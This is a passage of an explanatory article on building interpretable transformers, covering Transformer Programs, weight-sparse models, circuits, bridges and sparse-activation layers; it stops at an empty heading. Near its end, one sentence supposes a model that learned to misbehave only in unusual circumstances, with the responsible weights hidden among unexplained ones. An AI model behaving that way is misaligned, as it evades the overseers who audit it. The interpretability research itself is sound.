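In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained a restricted transformer on examples and then converted it into Python.

In an ordinary transformer, every layer adds to a token's whole list of numbers, so different pieces of information overlap. A Transformer Program divides the list into named variables. It starts with two, the token and its position. Each attention head reads certain variables and writes its result to a new one. A variable can take only a small number of values, for instance eight.

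Each head learns which variable to match from, which to match against and which to copy. It also has a table, called a *predicate*, that pairs each value of the first variable with exactly one value of the second. At each position, the head finds the closest matching position and copies the third variable from there. If nothing matches, it copies from the start of the sequence.

In one task, the input is a sequence such as a1b2b2a, and the right answer is 1 because the earlier "a" was followed by 1. Friedman and colleagues trained a program with two attention heads. The first head copies the previous token to each position. The second matches each letter to a position where the copied token is the same letter. For the final "a", that position contains 1, which the head copies as the answer. The program got every test example right.

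For harder tasks, Friedman and colleagues added heads that count matches instead of copying one value. They also replaced the neuron layers with lookup tables. A table that reads two variables with eight values each has 64 rows, so the Python code can list every row.

Friedman and colleagues relax the choice of variables, predicates and table entries with Gumbel noise, as in gate networks, and lower the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01 during training. A converter then writes each head as a Python function made of if statements. The final classifier remains numerical. It gives each value of each variable a weight for every possible answer, adds up the weights and picks the answer with the highest total.

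### Accuracy on small tasks and real text

Friedman and colleagues measured the share of output symbols that were correct. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained new copies and also measured how often the whole answer was correct. The table's first two columns of numbers come from the 2023 programs, and the last comes from the best of the new copies. Inputs had at most 16 symbols for the bracket tasks and 8 for the others.

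| Task | Lines of Python | Symbols right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a sequence | 713 | 99.79% | 99.79% |
| Count how often each symbol occurs | 160 | 100% | 100% |
| Count the symbols that occur equally often | 423 | 98.40% | 97.45% |
| Sort | 635 | 99.83% | 100% |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 666 | 75.69% | 16.45% |
| Check brackets of one type | 892 | 99.30% | 98.60% |
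| Check brackets of two types | 733 | 99.09% | 95.75% |

Standard transformers did better than Transformer Programs on most tasks, and the difference grew as the tasks got larger. When Friedman and colleagues doubled both the input length and the number of different symbols to 16, Transformer Programs fell more than 50 points behind in the hardest case.

The low accuracy seems to come mainly from training, not the restricted design. For reversing a sequence, Friedman and colleagues knew a correct program with two heads and one lookup table, but training from random settings reached only about 24% accuracy. When they set the heads' choices and the table's inputs by hand, training the rest gave 99.9% accuracy in two runs out of three. When they also left the second head's choice of variables to training, accuracy fell to between 14% and 20%.

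They also trained programs on real text. In a task that labels names in news articles, the program's F1 score was 76.1%, compared with 70.5% for a standard transformer and 66.2% for a method that gives each word its most common label. The standard transformer was a weak baseline, because it was small and trained only on the task's roughly 14,000 sentences. On three of four text classification datasets, the program scored within about a point of a simple method that ignores word order. On the fourth, which sorts questions by topic, it scored 85.6%, compared with 74.8% for the simple method and 88.6% for the standard transformer.

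A reader can follow the logic of the text programs but sometimes has to guess what a variable's value stands for. One variable in the name-labelling program has a value shared by Australia, France, Spain and England, which is easy to name. Another of its values covers "at" and "In", but also "Saturday" and "match". A head copies this variable from the previous word, and the program is then more likely to label the current word as a place.

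Even a program whose individual values are clear can be hard to understand as a whole. One sorting program of about 300 lines contains no recognisable sorting method. One attention head looks for a 1 when filling early positions and for a 4 when filling later ones, and the classifier combines many such hints. Friedman and colleagues call some of these heuristics brittle.

### Finding errors in learned programs

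One of the counting programs that Lee and colleagues trained was right on every test example, but a solver then found that, given seven copies of 4, it returned 6 at every position instead of 7. The code showed that one function counted the 4s correctly, but the classifier could only output the labels 1 to 6, because no training example had needed a 7. Lee and colleagues ran another copy on all 335,922 possible inputs and found 42 errors, all on inputs in which some symbol appeared six or seven times. After they added such examples and retrained, all five new models were right on every input.

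The frequency-ranking program was harder to repair. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should return 4, 3, 1, but it returned 4, 4, 1. For second place, the rest of the program scored 3 slightly higher than 4, at 15.89 to 15.80. A correct count of the 4s then lowered the score for 3 by 8.58 and the score for 4 by only 1.45, so 4 won again. This explains one mistake, but Lee and colleagues could not work out the general method of the program, which has over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components.

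They also found a large discretisation gap. At one point in training, a relaxed model got 90.50% of additions right, while the program extracted from it got 14.16% right. Solvers also reach their limits quickly. On the task of counting equally frequent symbols, checking inputs of length seven took about 100 minutes, and checking inputs of length eight didn't finish in eight hours.

### Later discrete transformers

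In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) changed the relaxation so that weak options drop to exactly zero late in training, and let heads use graded scores as well as strict predicates. Accuracy on frequency ranking rose from 76.44% to 80.80%, and the program shrank from 1,334 lines to 894. Accuracy on counting equally frequent symbols rose from 66.78% to 91.81%, but Friedman and colleagues had already reached 98.40% with the original method. In Lee and colleagues' runs of this counting task, the share of answers that were entirely correct ranged from 32.0% to 97.5% depending on the random start. When they tried the 2025 changes on frequency ranking, average accuracy fell from 81.78% to 64.98%, so the improvement may depend on details of the set-up.

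Zhang and colleagues' transformer extends the idea to real numbers, such as the height of a falling object. Each attention head copies a single number, typically from a fixed distance back or from the largest or smallest value nearby, and two-input networks do the arithmetic. When Zhang and colleagues removed those networks, the model learned to find the larger of two numbers by copying it instead of calculating it. The choice of parts can thus determine which algorithm the model learns. Tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer.

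In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) built much more of the algorithm into the design. Their transformer has 280 adjustable parameters and evaluates Boolean expressions from the inside out. In "((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0))", it first replaces each inner bracketed expression with 1, then evaluates "1 AND 1". After training on expressions with one or two levels of brackets, the model had readable parameter values and evaluated deeper expressions perfectly. The input must be fully bracketed, and the design already includes a mechanism for finding the innermost brackets, so the model had relatively little left to learn.

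Some ordinary transformers also contain short programs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated small trained transformers into a version of RASP, then removed every line they could without changing more than 10% of the answers. One model that finds the most frequent character became a program of 16,201,616 lines, which they cut to three. Those lines count how often each character appears and output the one with the highest count.

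Models handled inputs longer than those in training on eight algorithmic tasks and 14 formal languages. The method worked on models for all eight tasks and nine of the languages. It failed on the models that could not handle longer inputs, and these probably hadn't learned a simple general algorithm. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though parts of one might.

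### Replacing attention heads with Python

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried this on the attention heads of real language models. They recorded each head's attention on a set of simple children's stories and gave a summary of the strongest links to another language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4. That model wrote a Python function that takes a sentence and predicts how much each token attends to every other. They then showed it the function's best and worst predictions, and it revised the function once. The process cost about $150 and produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B.

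A program's score measures how much its predicted attention overlaps with the real attention. It is the sum of the smaller of the predicted and real values for each pair of tokens, divided by the sum of the larger. Suppose a token gives 70% of its attention to the first token and 30% to the previous one, but the program predicts 100% for the first. The smaller values add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the score is 0.54.

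Each head then received the best-scoring program from its model's whole collection. In GPT-2, 95.8% of heads did better with a program written for another head. Average scores were 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, although an appendix gives 61% and 67% for the first two without explaining the difference. Many of the best programs are simple, and some mostly point to the first token.

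Hayes and colleagues replaced attention heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B with the programs, starting with the best-scoring ones. When they replaced a quarter of the heads (36 in GPT-2, 176 in TinyLlama and 168 in Llama-3B), average *perplexity*, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, rose by as little as 16%. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, the models did about as well as before with up to 30–40% of their heads replaced.

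Many heads hardly matter, so that result doesn't show that the programs captured what all those heads do. In TinyLlama, deleting the first quarter of the heads raised perplexity no more than replacing them with programs did. On the multiple-choice questions, deletion did about as well as replacement until roughly half of GPT-2's heads or a third of TinyLlama's were gone. Perplexity in GPT-2 and Llama-3B is better evidence that the programs captured what heads do, because replacement did less damage than deletion at every level tested. Programs of the wrong type did far more harm than deletion, raising perplexity by over 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads replaced.

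The edited model is a dense model with some readable parts. A program determines only where a head attends. Dense weights still determine what information the head copies from there, and the neuron layers and remaining heads are unchanged. Unlike a written description of a head, the code runs inside the model, so researchers can measure the harm its errors cause. The programs are not always fully readable, however, because they can call spaCy, a language-processing library whose standard English parsers are neural networks.

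## Transformers with most of their weights set to zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained new transformers in which nearly every weight is exactly zero, whereas replacing attention heads with programs leaves most of a dense model unchanged. The remaining weights are ordinary numbers, not gates or rules, but each neuron has so few connections that a person can list them. The models predict simple Python code, and for one small task the researchers could draw every part involved in a single diagram. Such models need far more compute to train and run than dense models of the same ability.

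### Training with a shrinking budget

A dense model can be made sparse after training by deleting its smallest weights, but this stops working long before 99.9% of the weights are gone. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models with Moderately Unstructured Sparse Weight Matrices* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for a Llama model with 7 billion weights. With the better of two methods for choosing which weights to delete, the model's perplexity rose from 5.5 to 6.9 when half of the weights were gone, to 10.4 at 60% and to 68.8 at 70%.

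Gao and colleagues impose the zeros during training, so the remaining weights can adapt. The network starts out dense. After every step of gradient descent, the training program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix contains 0.9, −0.6, 0.2, 0.1, −0.05 and 0.02, and only two weights can be kept. It becomes 0.9, −0.6, 0, 0, 0, 0. The next step adjusts all six numbers, including the zeros. If −0.6 shrinks to −0.3 and the third number jumps from 0 to 0.35, the third number is kept and the second becomes zero. Real steps are much smaller, so a zeroed weight can return only by displacing one that is itself close to zero.

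The budget of nonzero weights shrinks steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is left at the end. The limit applies to every matrix, including the ones that turn tokens into numbers. Each neuron and attention channel keeps at least four nonzero weights, because neurons that lose their connections tend to stop learning. The models also set the smallest three quarters of the activations to zero at many points.

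One part, a table that scores every possible next token from the current token alone, stays dense on purpose. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, it has about 4.2 million entries, but each clearly shows how likely one token is to follow another. Without the table, the sparse weights would have to store these pairs.

### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. Here are five of them.

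| Task | Choice |
|---|---|
| Close a string | Single or double quote, to match the opening one |
| Close a list | One bracket for a flat list, two for a nested one |
| Use a variable from earlier | `.add` if it is a set, `+=` if it is a string |
| Open a file | Read or write, judging by the file's name |
| End a line that says `while True` or `return True` | Colon or new line |

For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit in the model that could do it. A circuit consists of *nodes* and *edges*. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a *residual channel*, which is one position in a token's list of numbers. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a single neuron that reads one residual channel and writes to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

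The pruning program gives each node a switch. A node that is off keeps a constant value, its average over the training text, so it carries no information about the current input. The program then adjusts the switches, but not the model's weights, to minimise

task loss + c × number of nodes left on,

where c sets the price of a node. It trains the switches with a kind of straight-through estimator, as in some gate networks. Each switch has the same setting for every example and every token, so the circuit has to work for the whole task. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Getting good results took 256 pruning runs with different settings for each model and task.

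At any given target loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted the training text equally well. When Gao and colleagues switched off only a task's circuit, performance on that task collapsed.

Drori (*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, 2026) trained new models on simple English stories and mostly reproduced the result. On two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On a third task, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori also found pruned circuits that worked differently from the full model, so finding a small circuit is not enough to show that someone has understood the model.

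### Closing a string

The circuit for matching quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It begins with two neurons in the earliest neuron layer, which respond to the tokens that open a string.

| Token | "Quote detector" neuron | "Quote type" neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket and double quote | Positive | Positive |
| Bracket and single quote | Positive | Negative |

An attention head in layer 10 completes the circuit. In any attention head, each earlier token has a *key* and a *value*, and the current token has a *query*. An earlier token gets more attention the larger the product of its key and the query, and its value is the information it passes on. In this circuit, the quote detector supplies the key, the quote type supplies the value, and the query at the end of the string is always positive. The head therefore attends to the opening quote and copies its type.

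As an invented example, suppose the query is 1 and the key is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at 20 other tokens. A softmax gives the quote e^5 / (e^5 + 20), or about 88%, of the attention. The head then outputs 0.88 if the quote's value is +1, which favours a double quote, and −0.88 if it is −1, which favours a single quote.

Interpreting a circuit like this took a researcher roughly a day, including removing leftover nodes by hand and testing what each node does. One claim the researchers tested was that the query is constant. Fixing it at a single value across all the training text raised the model's loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the query entirely. A constant thus accounts for about four fifths of what the query contributes, and the rest varies with the text.

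The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, but this task uses only nine. The other 32 might matter on other text. At least one node in the circuit, which Gao and colleagues picked as an especially clean example, has the same meaning throughout the training text. It is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere.

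### Counting brackets and predicting failures

The circuit for closing lists uses an average to decide how many brackets to close, which a programmer probably wouldn't do. One attention channel detects opening brackets. Its head attends nearly equally to every token so far, so its output is the detector's average over the text, roughly the share of tokens that are opening brackets. A later head applies a threshold to this average, and the model closes two brackets if the average is above the threshold and only one if it is below.

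An average is a poor way to count because it also depends on the length of the text. The table, again with invented numbers, shows what should happen with a threshold of 0.075.

| Text so far | Tokens | Opening brackets | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 20 | 1 | 0.05 | One bracket, correct |
| Nested list | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | Two brackets, correct |
| Long nested list | 50 | 2 | 0.04 | One bracket, wrong |
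| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 30 | 3 | 0.10 | Two brackets, wrong |

Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict both mistakes, then got the model to make them. Long nested lists misled the full model as well as the pruned circuit, and an extra comment with unmatched brackets made the full model close a flat list twice. These predictions are better evidence of understanding than a low node count, because the inputs were unlike those used for pruning. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so they may be averaging too, although other ways of counting could fail there as well.

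The diagram of this circuit omits more than the one for quotes. The six channels it describes have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues also left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with another 1,217 edges, and rescaled some nodes to make up for removing redundant parts, such as a second attention layer that mostly amplifies the bracket average. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

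They could only partly explain the circuit for variable types. When the code says `current = set()`, one head copies the name "current" to the token `set()`. When "current" appears again much later, another head uses the name to find `set()` and copies the type. The seven attention channels involved have 100 edges to the rest of the network.

These circuits are sparse, but they aren't Boolean logic. In the bracket circuit, a node may be off, moderately active or strongly active, depending on whether the text is outside a list, in a flat list or in a nested one. Gao and colleagues tried to replace every node in their circuits with a step function that takes only two values. They often could, though the results were noisy. The replacement worked better in larger models with the same number of nonzero weights. It also tended to work better with more nonzero weights, but these make circuits bigger,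 so there may be a tradeoff between small circuits and on-or-off nodes.

### Width and the limit on size

In a network of a fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues improved both by making the network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. The wider network can represent everything the narrower one can, and its connections can be arranged in more ways. Each neuron also has fewer connections on average, so it is less likely to take part in unrelated computations.

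Training for longer doesn't have the same benefit. More training text improved the models' predictions, but it generally made the pruned circuits larger.

Widening has so far worked only up to a certain size. Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a year later Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge. A wider model also takes more computation to train. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights has 10 billion weights in total, and current training methods process all of them.

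### Why the zeros don't save computation

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability, both in training and in use. The processors that run neural networks can't easily skip zeros in arbitrary places, so it is hard to save computation by leaving out the multiplications by zero.

A modern GPU does most of its arithmetic in *tensor cores*, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. On Nvidia's H100 they can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for all the other arithmetic units together. When 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the tensor cores process more than 32,700 zeros along with about 33 useful numbers in a block of 128 by 256 weights.

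A program can instead use the slower units and skip the zeros. Judging by these speeds alone, this should be faster once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero, but in their tests it was faster only below 1%. A program that skips zeros has to look up where each weight belongs and fetch the matching activation from a scattered place in memory, whereas the chip can load a dense block all at once and reuse it.

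Skipping zeros is even harder when there are fewer of them. Lu and colleagues explain that when half of the weights are zero, the list of positions can take up as much memory as the weights themselves. Their program was the first to beat dense multiplication at that proportion of zeros on GPUs with fast memory.

Nvidia's tensor cores can skip zeros that follow a strict pattern, with at least two in every group of four neighbouring weights. This at most doubles the speed, even if far more than half of the weights are zero. *Compression Trinity* (2026), a survey of ways to shrink language models, explains that the pattern also causes trouble in training, because the zeros have to be grouped along one direction of the matrix but the backward pass uses its transpose.

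Training is inefficient in other ways too. To choose which weights to keep, the program calculates an update for every weight, including the zeros. The optimiser, a version of Adam, also stores running averages for every weight. Gao and colleagues tried storing them only for the most important weights, but training got worse. Many neurons also stop activating during training, which wastes the computation spent on them.

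They expect that better software and training methods could reduce the penalty a lot, but they don't think even a purpose-built chip could remove it. Such a chip would have to send each weight individually to the right multiplier, and the wiring would take up space that a dense chip can fill with more multipliers.

### What the method is for

Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to build a frontier model this way. In a short note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to pretrain a special model a downside of the approach, but one worth accepting because the circuits are so clean.

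One of their aims is to build a series of readable models to study, up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. If dense and sparse transformers learn the same kinds of circuits, researchers would know what to look for in frontier models. There is some evidence that the circuits are similar. The same tokens tend to be easy or hard for sparse and dense models to predict, about as consistently as for two dense models that started from different random weights. But two models could have difficulty with the same tokens and still use different circuits.

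The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented on the announcement by Gao and colleagues, asking how the method would scale to larger circuits. A model's high-level goals and principles, for example, presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues admit that circuits for complex behaviour would be enormous at this level of detail, so other AI systems might have to interpret them. They also say that capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

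### Bridges to a dense model

They also aim to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They train the sparse model alongside the dense one and connect the two with *bridges*, one before each attention layer and each neuron layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts them back.

Training rewards accurate conversion between the dense and sparse models in both directions. It also runs hybrids that start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and it rewards the sparse model when a hybrid's predictions match the dense model's. With four attention layers and four neuron layers, there are 2^8 = 256 ways to choose dense or sparse for each layer, but training covers only hybrids that switch once.

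Gao and colleagues tested this on a four-layer dense model. They gave it a string that opened with a double quote and found the channel for quote type in the sparse model. They calculated how that channel would change if the quote were single, used the bridge to convert the change, and added the result to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In another test, they edited a channel that indicates whether the current line should end with a colon. On the line `return True`, the edit made the dense model more likely to add a colon, though the effect was weaker.

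Both experiments show that a bridge can find and change this information in the dense model, but not that the dense model works out the answer in the same steps as the sparse one. Even without a sparse model, researchers can often find a direction in a dense model's activations that controls a simple property. A bridge would be more useful if the sparse circuit also predicted unexpected failures in its dense partner, as the bracket circuit did in its own model. Gao and colleagues suggest saving computation by training bridged models only on text related to one important behaviour, such as deception or refusing a request.

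### Splitting dense weights into sparse ones

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trained dense model and approximates each weight matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices, A × B. This adds a layer of units between A and B. Each unit connects a few inputs, through its column of A, to a few outputs, through its row of B. Researchers can switch off a unit as they would a neuron.

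They replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, then trained the nonzero values a little further. They also trained a sparse model from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, 26.77 million.

| | Split dense model | Sparse from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Training text used | 20.6 million tokens | 2,884 million tokens |
| Loss | 3.44 | 3.45 |

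The saving applies to anyone who already has the dense model, but the table doesn't count the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The circuits were about equally compact on two of four tasks. On the other two, switching off the circuit from the model trained sparse from scratch barely hurt that model's performance, so pruning had apparently missed the parts it used for those tasks.

Both models are also much denser than OpenAI's sparsest ones, with about 68% of their weights set to zero rather than 99.9%, so a unit may still have many connections. Yan and colleagues inspected six units from a circuit that compares numbers, and found that four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements and two to grammar or names. They also applied the method to a model with 27 billion weights, but replaced only one of its matrices.

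Researchers might instead start with a dense model and remove the connections it doesn't need. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies *interference weights*, connections that exist only because many features share too few channels. They can look like part of a circuit even though they do nothing useful or even do harm. If researchers could identify them all, they could hope to delete them and get a sparse model. So far, Turner and colleagues have studied them in a one-layer transformer.

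### Testing one weight at a time

A circuit explains what some weights do for one task, but the same weights may do other things elsewhere. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight has one describable role across all the training text.

They set the weight to zero, run the model on a large sample of text and record where its predictions change. They then give the most affected passages, with eight tokens of context on each side, to another language model, usually Gemini 3 Flash. That model writes up to 100 candidate descriptions, each a short Python function that returns true wherever the weight is supposed to matter.

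To score a description, they keep the weight only where the function returns true, and then only where it returns false. Suppose the model's loss is 2.3400 normally and 2.3404 with the weight removed everywhere. Keeping the weight only where the function returns true gives a loss of 2.3401, which undoes 75% of the increase. Keeping it only where the function returns false gives 2.3403, which undoes 25%. The score is the smaller of the first share and 1 minus the second, so it is 0.75 here, just enough to pass. A description also fails if it applies to more than half of all tokens, because a function that always returns true would otherwise get a perfect score.

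One weight in OpenAI's model easily passed the test with the description "the token is *import* or *from*". Restoring the weight only at those tokens undid all of the damage from removing it, while restoring it only at other tokens undid none.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested OpenAI's sparse model, two models that Drori had trained on the same stories (one sparse, one dense), and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on varied text. A weight counted as *robustly* interpretable only if its average score on ten new samples of text was reliably high. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed.

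| Model | Same text | One new sample | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest to compare because they share an architecture and training text. The sparse model's share of robustly interpretable weights was over six times the other's. Part of the lead of OpenAI's model may be due to Python, in which words like "import" have fixed roles. The results also depend on which language model writes the descriptions. Switching to a different one changed the shares by up to about 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

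Looking at a neuron's weights separately can reveal more than looking at the neuron as a whole. In OpenAI's model, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and different weights handle numbers with one, two or three digits. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron responds to verbs of speaking. Some of its weights raise its activation on words like "said" and "whispered", and others lower it on "thought" and "believed".

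### The weights that fail the test

Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the robust test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the great majority of all weights are accounted for, since most are zero and need no explanation. But counting the zeros makes the result sound better than it is, because understanding the model requires understanding the weights that do something. In a model with 10 million nonzero weights, an 85% failure rate would leave 8.5 million unexplained.

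Some of these weights probably have a clear role that the test can't express. The Python functions check only nearby tokens, so they can't easily express conditions such as "the sentence is about a person" or "this code is inside a loop". For one weight in the quote-closing circuit, the best score was −0.98 when the functions could check only the current token, and 0.83 when they could also check up to eight earlier tokens. Functions that look back further might describe more weights, and in this sense the shares in the table are lower limits.

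Other weights may really have several unrelated uses. Gao and colleagues found that concepts in their sparse models were often still spread over a few nodes that also had other uses, especially in harder tasks. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, says that much of what the sparse models compute remains unexplained. Passing the test shows only when a weight matters, not what it contributes or how it combines with others.

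Many more weights have too little effect to measure reliably. Among weights whose removal raised the average loss by at least 0.0001, roughly a quarter were robustly interpretable in the sparse models, well above the overall share. The unexplained weights may still matter, because a weight with a small average effect can have a large effect on rare inputs. A weight whose removal raises the loss by 5 on one token in a million raises the average by only 0.000005, so small that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim would flag its score as unreliable. If a model had learned to misbehave only in unusual circumstances, the weights responsible could easily be among the unexplained ones.

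## Layers with few active neurons or with named concepts

A model can have readable units even when nearly all of its weights are nonzero. Some researchers let only a few neurons fire on each token, which encourages each neuron to specialise. Others add a layer whose units stand for concepts that people or programs named before training. Both designs leave much of the model as hard to read as before, but they seem to reduce efficiency less than setting 99.9% of the weights to zero.

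### Eight active neurons per layer

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. Each neuron layer has 8,192 neurons, but for each token the model keeps only the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A researcher can therefore list the eight contributions that add up to the layer's output. During training, neurons that almost never fire get new random weights.

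To measure readability, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the passages that activated a neuron most strongly and had it write a description of the neuron. Using only that description, GPT-4o-mini then had to identify which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. The table shows average scores over 100 neurons per model.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
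|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, eight active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Width alone accounts for only a small part of the gain. The researchers also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a clear theme in each, such as planning verbs, loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. But the test is weighted towards passages that activate a neuron strongly, so a neuron could have a second meaning at weaker activations and still score well. Bricken and colleagues had found neurons with several meanings even when only one neuron could fire at a time.

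A few neurons can reproduce a single prediction. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. With 11 neurons left on and all others set to zero, it kept 95% of that probability. Some of the 11 respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", one responds to hunger, and later ones promote verbs and finally "eat". When the researchers set the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" and "ate" became much less likely. Switching off the 11 neurons left about a fifth of the original probability, so other neurons can partly replace them. On 14 of 15 further prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough, with a median of 12.

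These results are narrower than the ones for weight-sparse models. Each circuit explains one prediction that the model was already confident about, whereas the circuits of Gao and colleagues had to work for every example of a task. The circuits also leave out attention, which has to carry the information about hunger to the end of the sentence. The 40 attention heads that can do this are dense and stay on throughout.

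### The cost in width

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and different limits on active neurons, and fitted the formula

loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015).

K is the number of active neurons per layer. M is the total number of neurons per layer divided by 256, the number of values the model keeps for each token. Doubling the width lowers the loss by about 2.6%, and doubling the number of active neurons lowers it by about 1%.

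A layer with fewer active neurons (K) needs a larger width (M) to keep the same loss. The product M^0.038 × K^0.015 must stay constant, so if K falls by some factor, M must rise by that factor to the power 0.015/0.038, or about 0.4. Cutting K from 64 to 8 is a factor of 8, and 8^0.4 is about 2.3, so the paper concludes that strong sparsity needs only about 2.3 times the width.

That figure is rough, since the ranges for the two exponents allow anything from 1.9 to 3.0. The formula also predicts a loss of 1.44 for the main sparse model, which reached 1.466. This error is more than half the increase in loss that the formula attributes to cutting K from 64 to 8.

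The comparison also starts from a layer that is already sparse. The dense model with the same loss as the main sparse model has an eighth of its width. The formula gives a similar factor of about 7, which is 128^0.4, because going from 1,024 active neurons to 8 is a 128-fold reduction. The sparse model still does some computation for its idle neurons, because it has to calculate every activation to find the eight largest. Very wide layers also waste neurons. With 16,384 neurons per layer and eight active, 22.9% almost never fired.

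Another experiment suggests why narrower dense layers are harder to read. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. A typical dense neuron got 80% of its content from about 150 sparse neurons, and one mixed body parts with expressions of time. Superposition predicts this mixing, which appears here in a model of natural language rather than in a toy model with invented features. Nobody has yet tested whether the formula holds for larger models or more varied text.

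### Softer sparsity and specialised experts

Elhage and colleagues had tried a gentler method in 2022, the *softmax linear unit*. It multiplies each neuron's input by that input's share in a softmax over the whole layer. Inputs of 4, 1 and 1 become about 3.64, 0.05 and 0.05, so strong neurons suppress weak ones. But the weak outputs aren't zero, and later layers can still use them. Elhage and colleagues warned that lower activity can hide neurons with several meanings instead of eliminating them, as Korznikov and colleagues note.

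Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, compared this unit with several other designs on records of chess games. Chess is a useful test because researchers know the true position after every move. They measured how well the best single neuron indicated each property of the board, and how well they could reconstruct the board from all the neurons together. All the models predicted moves about equally well.

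| Model | Best single neuron | Reconstructing the board |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Softmax linear units | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, better version | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Monet is a mixture-of-experts model designed to give each expert a single meaning, but it scored below the standard dense model. Yang and colleagues designed MoE-X, which has eight experts and uses two on each token. It replaces negative activations with zero, which cut the average number of nonzero activations from about 4,091 to 166. It also sends each token to the experts predicted to have the fewest active neurons. Most of its advantage over an ordinary mixture of experts comes from zeroing negative activations, which raised the reconstruction score to 0.829 without the special routing. In preliminary tests, the sparsest models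 weren't always the most readable.

Another approach treats a whole expert as the readable unit. In the image models of *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024), one of 32 experts handled alligators, limousines and a quilt. As the number of experts rose to 1,024, they became steadily more specialised, and many served a single class or a group of related classes. In toy models, *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that experts that kept more features separate were generally used less often overall, but more often when those features were present.

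*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons in ordinary mixture-of-experts language models have fewer meanings than those in dense models, and argues that people can therefore read entire experts as modules. But Korznikov and colleagues, citing other work, describe the active units of such models as still polysemantic. Both could be right, because neurons with fewer meanings can still have several. In either case, a label such as "legal text" describes when the model uses an expert, but not what the expert's thousands of neurons compute.

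### Concept bottlenecks

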